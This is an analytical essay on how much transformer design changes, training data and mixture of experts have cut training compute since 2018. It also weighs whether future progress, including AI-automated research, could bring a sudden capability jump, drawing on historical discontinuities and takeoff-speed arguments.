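Estimates of the compute-equivalent gain from mixture of experts differ widely. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons and settled on a factor of at most 2, while Sanderson and colleagues give 7 to 11. The 7 comes from Google's Switch Transformer, which trained about seven times as fast as an ordinary model with the same arithmetic per token. The 11 comes from comparing the chip time used for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. These models also differ in their data, attention and chips, so the comparison doesn't isolate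 the effect of mixture of experts.

The estimate of 2 may be too low because many comparisons give both models the same number of active parameters and the same amount of text. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) instead fixed the total training compute and looked for the best model at each level of sparsity, the share of experts that a token does not use. The best sparse models had more parameters in total but fewer active ones. Each token therefore took less compute, and the models could train on more text within the same total, an advantage that is lost when a comparison fixes the amount of text.

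Abnar and colleagues found that loss fell as sparsity rose at every budget they tested, and that the benefit did not shrink as budgets grew. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern. One informal reading of Abnar and colleagues' curves gives a gain of about 3x when one expert in eight is active and 6x when one in 32 is, provided the model also gets three or six times as much text per active parameter, respectively. If that is right, mixture of experts has saved more training compute than the seven components in this history combined.

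These figures leave out some drawbacks. Chips have to hold all the experts in memory and exchange data when a token's experts are on different chips. Sparse models also did worse on reading comprehension than ordinary models with the same loss. Abnar and colleagues suspect this is because sparse models do less computation per token when answering.

### Better training data

Better training data may have contributed more than better model designs. An experiment published in September 2026 trained models with different combinations of model recipe and text collection, using one openly documented recipe and one public collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and included optimizers and training settings as well as the parts of the block. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, which consists of web pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which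 is much larger and more carefully filtered.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, changing the recipe alone gave a 3.7-fold gain, and changing the data alone gave a 12-fold gain. Changing both gave a gain of about 1.57-fold a year, or roughly 15-fold over the six years, far less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two separate gains.

The experiment measured average scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because losses on different texts aren't comparable. Models trained on different data might do better on other tests. Filtering may matter more for small models, which have less room for useless text. The recipes may also have been at a disadvantage. Some features of OLMo 2, such as QK-norm, mainly keep large runs stable, and grouped-query attention, which other models of the period used, would not have raised the scores.

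### Claims of faster progress

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that improvements in methods now amount to about a factor of 4 a year. He wrote that AI companies regularly find "compute multipliers", most of them around 1.2, some around 2 and a few around 10. He has access to unpublished results, but a factor of 4 every year for seven years would come to about 16,000, far more than any controlled experiment has found for changes to the transformer.

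Byrnes (2026) tried to reconcile these figures in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience training language models, divides progress into several kinds. He estimates that changes to architecture and optimizers have gained less than a factor of 10 since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. In his account, better data, long context and faster programs brought further gains.

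Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some progress twice. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips, and the extra communication between them reduces this to 40 percent. If its engineers get it back to 60, they might call this a multiplier of 1.5, but an outside estimate would already count that improvement as part of the company's larger supply of compute. Published figures for chip use fit this account. A commenter on his post listed 46 percent for PaLM in 2022 and 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 in 2024, so years of engineering seem mostly to have prevented a decline.

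Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a model to match GPT-2. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while training with nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes divides this reduction into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for faster programs and 8 for better data. The factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit that total, so they only show that his account is possible.

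Another commenter noted that Amodei was also describing the rate in 2025, not an average since 2018. The commenter who listed the figures for chip use objected that Byrnes had relied on experiments that left out many newer techniques, such as the Muon optimizer, which the commenter estimated at about a factor of 2. Byrnes then revised his post and raised his estimate for learning methods from 3–5 to about 10.

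In a later post for Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho gave an even higher estimate of progress than Amodei's, about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. This includes data and post-training as well as algorithms. He notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so his rate implies a million-fold gain between two models with fairly similar designs. He thinks better data explains much of that gain and scale-dependent changes explain some of the rest, but he isn't sure that they account for all of it.

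Observational data are unlikely to settle the matter soon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute and found a very wide range of rates of improvement. There were too few suitable models to test whether the gains depended on scale.

### Gains that FLOP counts miss

Compute-equivalent gain measures only training arithmetic, which several of the seven components were not designed to reduce. The table combines results from the small tests above with measurements from earlier experiments.

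| Component | Gain in training FLOP | Main benefit that this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-layer normalization | About 1.9 in one small test | Fewer failed runs |
| RMSNorm | 1.1 or less | About 4 to 7 percent less running time |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.3 to 1.9 | Easier extension to longer texts |
| SwiGLU | About 1.2 | None clearly shown |
| Grouped-query attention | About 1 | Generation about five times as fast in one test |
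| Multi-head latent attention | About 1 | A cache 72 percent smaller than with eight shared heads |
| FlashAttention | 1 | Training up to three times as fast on long texts |

FlashAttention is the clearest example of the difference between saving compute and saving time. Its compute-equivalent gain in Sanderson and colleagues' larger model was 1.00, but it shortened training from 484 to 320 minutes. A laboratory that rents chips by the hour would pay about a third less for that training run.

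The benefit of long context is harder to quantify. Gundlach and colleagues trained their models on sequences of only 128 tokens, where the KV cache is tiny and attention takes little time, so their results don't measure the benefit of being able to read 128,000 tokens. Byrnes thinks the changes that made this possible are very important but gives no figure for them.

Measured by performance for a given amount of training compute, a model that takes less compute to run can look like a step backwards. Meta trained its smallest LLaMA model for a long time, although the same training compute could have produced a larger and better model that took more compute to run.

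Expressing the benefit of stability in FLOP requires knowing how often runs fail. If one run in three diverged at the end and had to start again, a successful model would take 1.5 runs on average, so a change that prevented all failures would reduce the average compute needed by a factor of 1.5. Small experiments rarely show this benefit because small models usually train without trouble.

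## Whether piecemeal change makes a sudden jump less likely

If the coming years resemble 2018 to 2025, new parts for the transformer will not cause a sudden jump. In controlled experiments, all the changes of those years except mixture of experts together reduced training compute by a factor of about 4 at most. It is much harder to say what this record implies about a future with a new kind of model, or with AI systems doing the research.

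Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the size of a gain can be expressed as time:

| Gain in training compute | Equivalent growth in compute |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 6 weeks |
| 4 times | 10 months |
| 10 times | 17 months |
| 125 times | 3 years |

To cause a jump worth years of earlier progress, a single component would need to bring a gain of perhaps a hundredfold, and developers would have to adopt it quickly. The gain would actually have to be larger, because the table includes only growth in compute, and methods and data have been improving too.

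### The argument for continuity

Past gains from changes to the transformer were small, so no single one moved capability far. Developers could measure most of them on small models, which gave some warning before a large run. Other laboratories soon learned about them through publication, which kept any one laboratory from getting far ahead. The argument is that progress should stay gradual if future changes resemble past ones in all these ways.

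The assumption that laboratories share their improvements has become weaker, since OpenAI no longer publishes the designs of its leading models. A laboratory that kept a tenfold efficiency gain secret would look to outsiders as if it had 17 months of extra compute growth.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a more general case for gradual progress in 2018. He argued that a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would be easier to build and have almost as much impact, so weaker systems should transform the world before the most powerful ones arrive. He defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which the world economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than any growth of the world economy in modern history.

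Christiano thought the best argument against his view was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which are closely related but differ enormously in what they have achieved. He considered the analogy weak because evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers try to make every generation of AI as useful as they can.

The history of the transformer fits his first claim well. Multi-query attention came before grouped-query attention and had more drawbacks. Rabe and Staats saved memory with a method that FlashAttention later made fast. Relative position schemes came before rotary embeddings.

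Google DeepMind made a related assumption, "approximate continuity", in its 2025 paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. It assumed that capabilities will not jump as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow smoothly. If so, safety methods tested on one generation of models should mostly still work on the next. The assumption still allows capability to rise very fast in calendar time, for example if AI systems multiplied research effort tenfold within months.

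### Jumps in other technologies

The historical evidence for continuity comes mainly from *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020). Grace and her colleagues looked for abrupt advances in 38 technological trends and measured each advance by how many years of progress it equalled at the previous rate. Ten advances clearly equalled more than a century of progress. Such jumps occurred about once per thousand years in each trend, but they accounted for 14 percent of all progress. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the team chose many of the trends in the hope of finding jumps.

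| Event | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | The speed of the fastest liners | About four times as fast |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosives up to about twice as effective as TNT | About 4,500 times as effective |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | About 14 hours from Moscow to New York | About 24 minutes |
| The superconductor YBCO, 1987 | Superconductivity up to about 30 kelvin | Above 90 kelvin |

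The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic is the most instructive case for the transformer, because gradual improvement produced a sudden jump. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they could not set the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were far faster than ships, so the record rose sharply.

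Steady progress can produce an abrupt rise in a benchmark score if the test requires a minimum input length or number of correct steps in a row. FlashAttention, for example, left the attention formula unchanged, yet it gave transformers their first better-than-chance score on Path-X, a task with long inputs.

Grace found more jumps in individual features of products, such as the size of ships, than in other measures. Trends in features averaged 4.6 jumps of any size, and other trends averaged 0.7. By analogy, single benchmarks should be more prone to jumps than AI capability as a whole.

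The study covered only two AI trends, which Grace acknowledges is few, and found no substantial jump in either. In 2012, the image-recognition network AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stood out.

She also noticed that jumps tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, an abrupt advance in AI would be a reason to expect progress to remain faster than before.

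AI Impacts, which conducted the study, is cautious about applying it to AI. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found no convincing argument that a large jump is more likely in AI than the very low base rate for all technologies suggests, but left the question open. That base rate is also of limited use here because it covers jumps worth a century of progress. A jump worth three years would be dramatic in AI, and jumps of that size have probably been much more common.

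### Including the transformer in the record

A record that starts in 2018 leaves out the largest known change in the design of language models, the introduction of the transformer in 2017. This makes architectural progress look more gradual than it was.

Progress looks much less gradual when the transformer itself is included. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that it was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the compute levels of 2017, a gain equal to 2.7 years of fivefold annual growth. They conclude that progress is "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest", with rare changes of architecture between long periods of refinement. They also suggest that future progress may depend on finding new architectures.

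But the 77-fold gain did not appear as a jump in 2017. Vaswani and colleagues reported translation scores about 2 BLEU points above the previous best, a clear improvement. One participant in a later online debate about continuity argued that a graph of language models' prediction error over time shows hardly any break when transformers appear.

The shift to the transformer was gradual in at least two ways. Researchers had added its main ingredient, attention, to recurrent translation networks about three years earlier, and the 2017 design kept the attention and removed the recurrence. The transformer's advantage also grew with compute, so developers got most of the benefit only as they trained larger models. GPT-3, which came three years later, used about 14,000 times as much compute as the larger of the 2017 translation models.

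The transformer therefore weakens the claim that gains are always small but supports the claim that they arrive gradually. For its gains to arrive abruptly, researchers would have had to discover it much later, for example in 2026 after years of building ever larger LSTMs, when they could have applied it at full scale within months.

### A rough estimate of the rate

The choice of starting date matters. The following estimate is illustrative and comes from no published source. A "tenfold" architectural change is defined here as one that cuts the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of at least ten. Not counting mixture of experts, there have been none in the eight years since late 2018. There has been one, the transformer, in the 14 years since late 2012, when the deep learning boom began.

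Suppose such changes happen at random, at a constant but unknown rate λ per year. The estimate needs a starting assumption about λ, and a standard choice is the Jeffreys prior, which gives each possible rate a weight proportional to 1/√λ. After *n* changes in *T* years, the chance of at least one more in the next *t* years is then

$$P = 1 - \left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^{n+1/2}$$

Based on the record since 2018, the estimated chance of a sudden jump in the next five years is 1 − (8/13)<sup>0.5</sup>, or 22 percent. Based on the record since 2012, it is 1 − (14/19)<sup>1.5</sup>, or 37 percent. The table also shows estimates under a second starting assumption, which gives all rates equal weight, and estimates that count mixture of experts as a tenfold change.

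| Record | Tenfold changes | Chance in five years, Jeffreys prior | Chance in five years, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2018 | 0 in 8 years | 22% | 38% |
| Since 2012 | 1 in 14 years | 37% | 46% |
| Since 2018, with mixture of experts | 1 in 8 years | 52% | 62% |
| Since 2012, with mixture of experts | 2 in 14 years | 53% | 60% |

Mixture of experts may or may not belong in the count. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with a factor of 2, but *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two papers with estimates of 7 and 20. Including it changes the count more than moving the starting date does.

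With so few events, the result depends heavily on the starting assumption. The model also assumes a constant rate, although far more people and computers now search for improvements than in 2012, and AI systems are beginning to help. It treats each change as a single event with a date, whereas the transformer's advantage grew over years. Both starting dates were chosen with hindsight, one to exclude the transformer and the other to include it. The count covers only published designs, so it would miss a secret tenfold change.

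A tenfold change equals 17 months of compute growth, and past components took months or years to spread, so a change of that size is not yet a sudden jump. The chance that a single new architecture causes a jump equal to three years of compute growth should therefore be lower than the percentages in the table.

The estimate also covers only architecture. Epoch AI lists another estimate that early reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. Developers achieved this without replacing any part of the block.

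### A new paradigm near its ceiling

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who estimated architectural gains since 2018 at less than tenfold, draws almost the opposite lesson from them. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he contrasts two views of machine learning. In one, researchers pursuing a particular approach soon get close to the best results their data and hardware allow. In the other, every approach has room for a huge number of improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and together multiply efficiency many times over.

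Byrnes thinks the small gains since 2018 favour the first view, though he doesn't consider this strong evidence. He also expects a different kind of AI to replace language models eventually. If researchers quickly reach the limits of any approach, little time would pass between the first working version of this new AI and a very powerful one.

He gives two reasons why the new kind might develop even faster than language models did. Its abilities would not depend on training data, so researchers would not have to wait for better data. And getting it from a random starting state to AGI would take little compute, so they could run many experiments quickly.

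In an earlier essay, *Foom & Doom 1: Brain in a Box in a Basement* (2025), Byrnes argued that anyone who expects a smooth transition has to name a bottleneck that takes a long time to remove. Compute is one candidate. Based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games, a commenter on the essay estimated that an AI would need 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from the level of a skilled human to strongly superhuman, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations of human ability. At the recent rate of growth, that increase in compute would take two to three and a half years. The commenter expected smaller returns in practice, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase, in which case the same gain would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

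The transformer's history suggests other possible reasons a sudden jump is less likely. FlashAttention needed two years and two rewrites to make good use of the chips it ran on. An early method of sharing keys and values had clear drawbacks, and a better compromise took more than three years to arrive. A new kind of AI would at first run on chips and software that companies had optimized for transformers, so its early versions might be slow even if the method were excellent.

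The claim that researchers soon reach the ceiling is also open to doubt. Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size stood for more than two years before DeepMind corrected it, and that correction is the second-largest gain in Gundlach and colleagues' account. Byrnes replies that the mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and that researchers then found it fairly soon.

The likelihood of a sudden jump depends mainly on how much compute the new kind of AI would need. If it needed as much as today's largest models, developers would probably scale it up over several years, as they did with the transformer. If a small group could train it in days, most of the known bottlenecks would disappear. The history of transformer components can't show how much compute it would need, because they were all changes to the same kind of model.

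People also disagree about what a record of small gains can show. During a published discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger pointed out that whether a much better algorithm exists is a fact about the world. He asked why the low impact of most innovations should make such an algorithm less likely to exist.

One answer is that the record is evidence about what researchers have found so far, which does not settle whether a far better algorithm exists. If one were within reach, related but worse algorithms probably would be too, and someone would likely find those first. But this reasoning applies mainly to the kinds of designs people have tried. Nearly all of the 51 variants tested in 2021 and the 19 tested in 2026 were modifications of the transformer, so their failures are weak evidence about designs that start from something else.

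### Replacing most of the attention layers

Some recent models fall near the boundary between a transformer with a new part and a new architecture. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, both released in 2025, use full attention in only a quarter of their layers and a form of linear attention in the rest.

Ordinary attention compares each query with every stored key. Without the softmax, a model can do the same sums in a different order:

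$$\sum_{s\le t} (q_t\cdot k_s)\,v_s = \Big(\sum_{s\le t} v_s k_s^T\Big)\,q_t = S_t\,q_t$$

The matrix *S* summarizes all the earlier tokens. For each new token, the model adds *v<sub>t</sub>k<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup>* to *S* and multiplies the updated matrix by the query, so it no longer needs the individual keys and values.

For a head of 128 numbers, the matrix *S* has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries, however long the text is. Full attention stores 256 numbers per token for such a head, so its cache becomes larger than *S* after 64 tokens. At 131,072 tokens, the cache is 2,048 times as large as *S*. Using linear attention in three of every four layers therefore cuts the cache for a long text by about 75 percent.

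A matrix of fixed size can't remember everything. It can keep at most 128 values fully apart, because there is only room for 128 mutually perpendicular keys, and with more tokens the stored values start to interfere. Both models therefore use an update called the delta rule, which first removes part of what the matrix already holds for a key:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^T$$

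If the key has length 1 and β is 1, reading the matrix with *k<sub>t</sub>* after the update returns exactly *v<sub>t</sub>*, so the new value has replaced the old one. A smaller β replaces only part of the old value. In both models, old contents also fade. The remaining full-attention layers can still look up an exact detail from much earlier in the text.

Switching from full to linear attention is in one sense as piecemeal as the other changes, since the residual stream and the feed-forward layers can stay as they are. Developers can mix the two kinds of layer in any proportion and can later reverse the choice. MiniMax used linear attention in seven of every eight layers of its M1 model, then returned to full attention in all layers of M2 a few months later. According to Raschka, MiniMax's developers had found linear attention less accurate on reasoning and long conversations.

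In another sense the change is fundamental, because it brings back something the 2017 design removed from recurrent networks: a fixed-size summary that the model updates token by token. If a developer also replaced the remaining quarter of the attention layers, the result would no longer be a transformer in the usual sense, although no single step would have been larger than the ones before. The transformer itself came about in a similar way, when Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence from networks that already had attention.

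Introducing a change piecemeal doesn't limit how much it can achieve. Two more specific facts count against a jump from mixed designs. Their main known benefit is that they need less compute to process long texts, not that they save much training compute. Developers have also been publicly increasing the share of linear layers, with mixed results.

### Gains that appear only at scale

The continuity argument relies on small-scale tests to warn of a sudden jump. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a change whose effect depends on scale can look modest in such tests, and that some changes might even improve large models while making small ones worse.

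An invented example shows how this could happen. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their modern transformer with a curve whose exponent is 0.093. Suppose a new design has an exponent of 0.119, an improvement as large as the transformer's over the LSTM, but a poor start, so that it catches up only at 10²³ FLOP. Extending the curves gives these losses:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Transformer | New design |
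|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.73 | 4.36 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.09 | 3.32 |
| 10²³ | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.18 | 2.13 |

The last difference looks tiny, but at that point the transformer would need about 11 times as much compute to match the new design. A laboratory that compared the two designs only at 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly the size of the runs in the 2026 test of modifications, would have rejected a tenfold improvement.

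A laboratory that compared them at several sizes would have seen the gap shrink from 0.64 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 0.23 at 10²⁰ FLOP, which is a strong hint that the lines will cross. Developers do make such extrapolations. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from runs that used at most a thousandth of its compute.

The real history is also more reassuring than the example. Sanderson and colleagues concluded that the most valuable advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A critic replied that the three largest advances they discuss, the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention, all first appeared in experiments of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a ten-millionth of the compute used in today's largest runs. The benefit of multi-query attention for larger models also follows from simple arithmetic about memory.

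These three cases are a biased sample. They are famous because they were large single advances, and large advances are easier to spot in small experiments. A change that helped only above 10²⁴ FLOP might still be undiscovered, since few organizations can afford experiments at that scale.

Small tests can also overstate a change's benefit. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. HybridNorm, for example, diverged in the larger models of the 2026 test. Such failures waste compute, but they don't cause upward jumps.

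Forethought describes scale-dependent improvements as a series of pools, each of which becomes available when compute passes a certain level. In this picture, a change that would give a threefold gain today might give a hundredfold gain if it were discovered years later, when training runs were much larger. A late discovery is therefore the most plausible way for a new component to cause a sudden jump.

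The same reasoning suggests that long delays should be rare, because the advantage of a scale-dependent change grows with compute, and even a clumsy version stands out. Forethought imagines a world that had not discovered the transformer by 2026. A badly made transformer might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, and researchers could hardly overlook that. A sudden jump would require many well-funded laboratories to miss a change that was becoming easier to notice every year.

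Forethought also concludes that if each level of compute opens a new pool of improvements, the size of past pools is a poor guide to the size of the next. Scale dependence therefore makes the record since 2018 weaker evidence both for and against a sudden jump.

### Many small gains in a short time

A sudden jump could come from many small improvements in quick succession rather than a single large discovery. Thirteen independent gains of 1.2-fold would combine to give more than a tenfold gain, and AI systems might find such improvements much faster than people have.

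Computers have searched for transformer parts before. Google researchers found the Swish function in 2017 with an automated search, and a similar search in 2021 produced squared ReLU. Both are now in use, but neither made much difference by itself. The Evolved Transformer, which also came from an automated search, did worse than the ordinary design in the 2021 comparison. Those programs could only recombine operations that people had listed in advance, whereas AI agents based on language models can read papers, propose new ideas and write the code to test them.

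A lack of compute for small experiments would probably not hold them back. Suppose one idea in ten works, and testing each idea takes three runs of the size used in the 2026 study. Finding 13 improvements would then take 390 runs and about 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a seven-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. Confirming each of the 13 in a run a hundredth of Grok 4's size would take about another 13 percent of Grok 4's training compute.

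A bigger obstacle is that gains can overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several changes, the total gain was less than the product of the separate gains. If future gains overlapped as much, a tenfold gain would take 16 to 56 improvements of 1.2-fold each, depending on the analysis of their experiment, instead of the 13 needed if gains multiplied fully. There may not be that many left to find, since few of the variants tested in 2021 and 2026 clearly helped.

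Past rates of improvement also allow a rough estimate, assuming that architectural changes cut the compute needed by a factor of 4 over seven years and that AI systems made the search for such changes ten times as fast. One year would then bring ten years' worth of gains, or a factor of about 7. That equals 15 months of compute growth, so progress would speed up markedly but would not jump ahead by several years.

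But AI systems could improve more than architecture. They could also write training data, design practice problems and tune the training process. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho estimated that all such software progress together was about tenfold a year. Ten years of progress at that rate in a single year would be a factor of ten billion. That figure is implausible, and mainly illustrates how much depends on which kind of progress speeds up and whether it can continue without more compute.

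Economists' models of this feedback loop depend mostly on one number, *r*, the return on research. Each doubling of total research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by 2<sup>*r*</sup>. More efficient software lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Published estimates of *r* include values above and below 1.

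Ho thinks these estimates contain two errors with opposite effects. They assume too low a rate of software progress, which makes *r* look too small, but they also attribute gains from additional training compute to research, which makes *r* look too large. He now considers a runaway feedback loop less likely than he did before studying the question, although he doesn't think lack of compute rules it out. He puts the chance of an improvement of five orders of magnitude within one year of automated research at roughly 15 percent. That would be a sudden jump, equivalent to about seven years of compute growth.

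There is little evidence from practice. AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by only 1 percent, using a program that a computer can check quickly, whereas testing a new kind of layer takes training runs at several sizes. Figures for the share of a laboratory's code or research work that AI systems do don't settle the question either, because they don't measure how much compute the results save. Laboratories could provide better evidence by publishing the compute-equivalent gains that their AI systems find each year, measured against a fixed older model at more than one scale.
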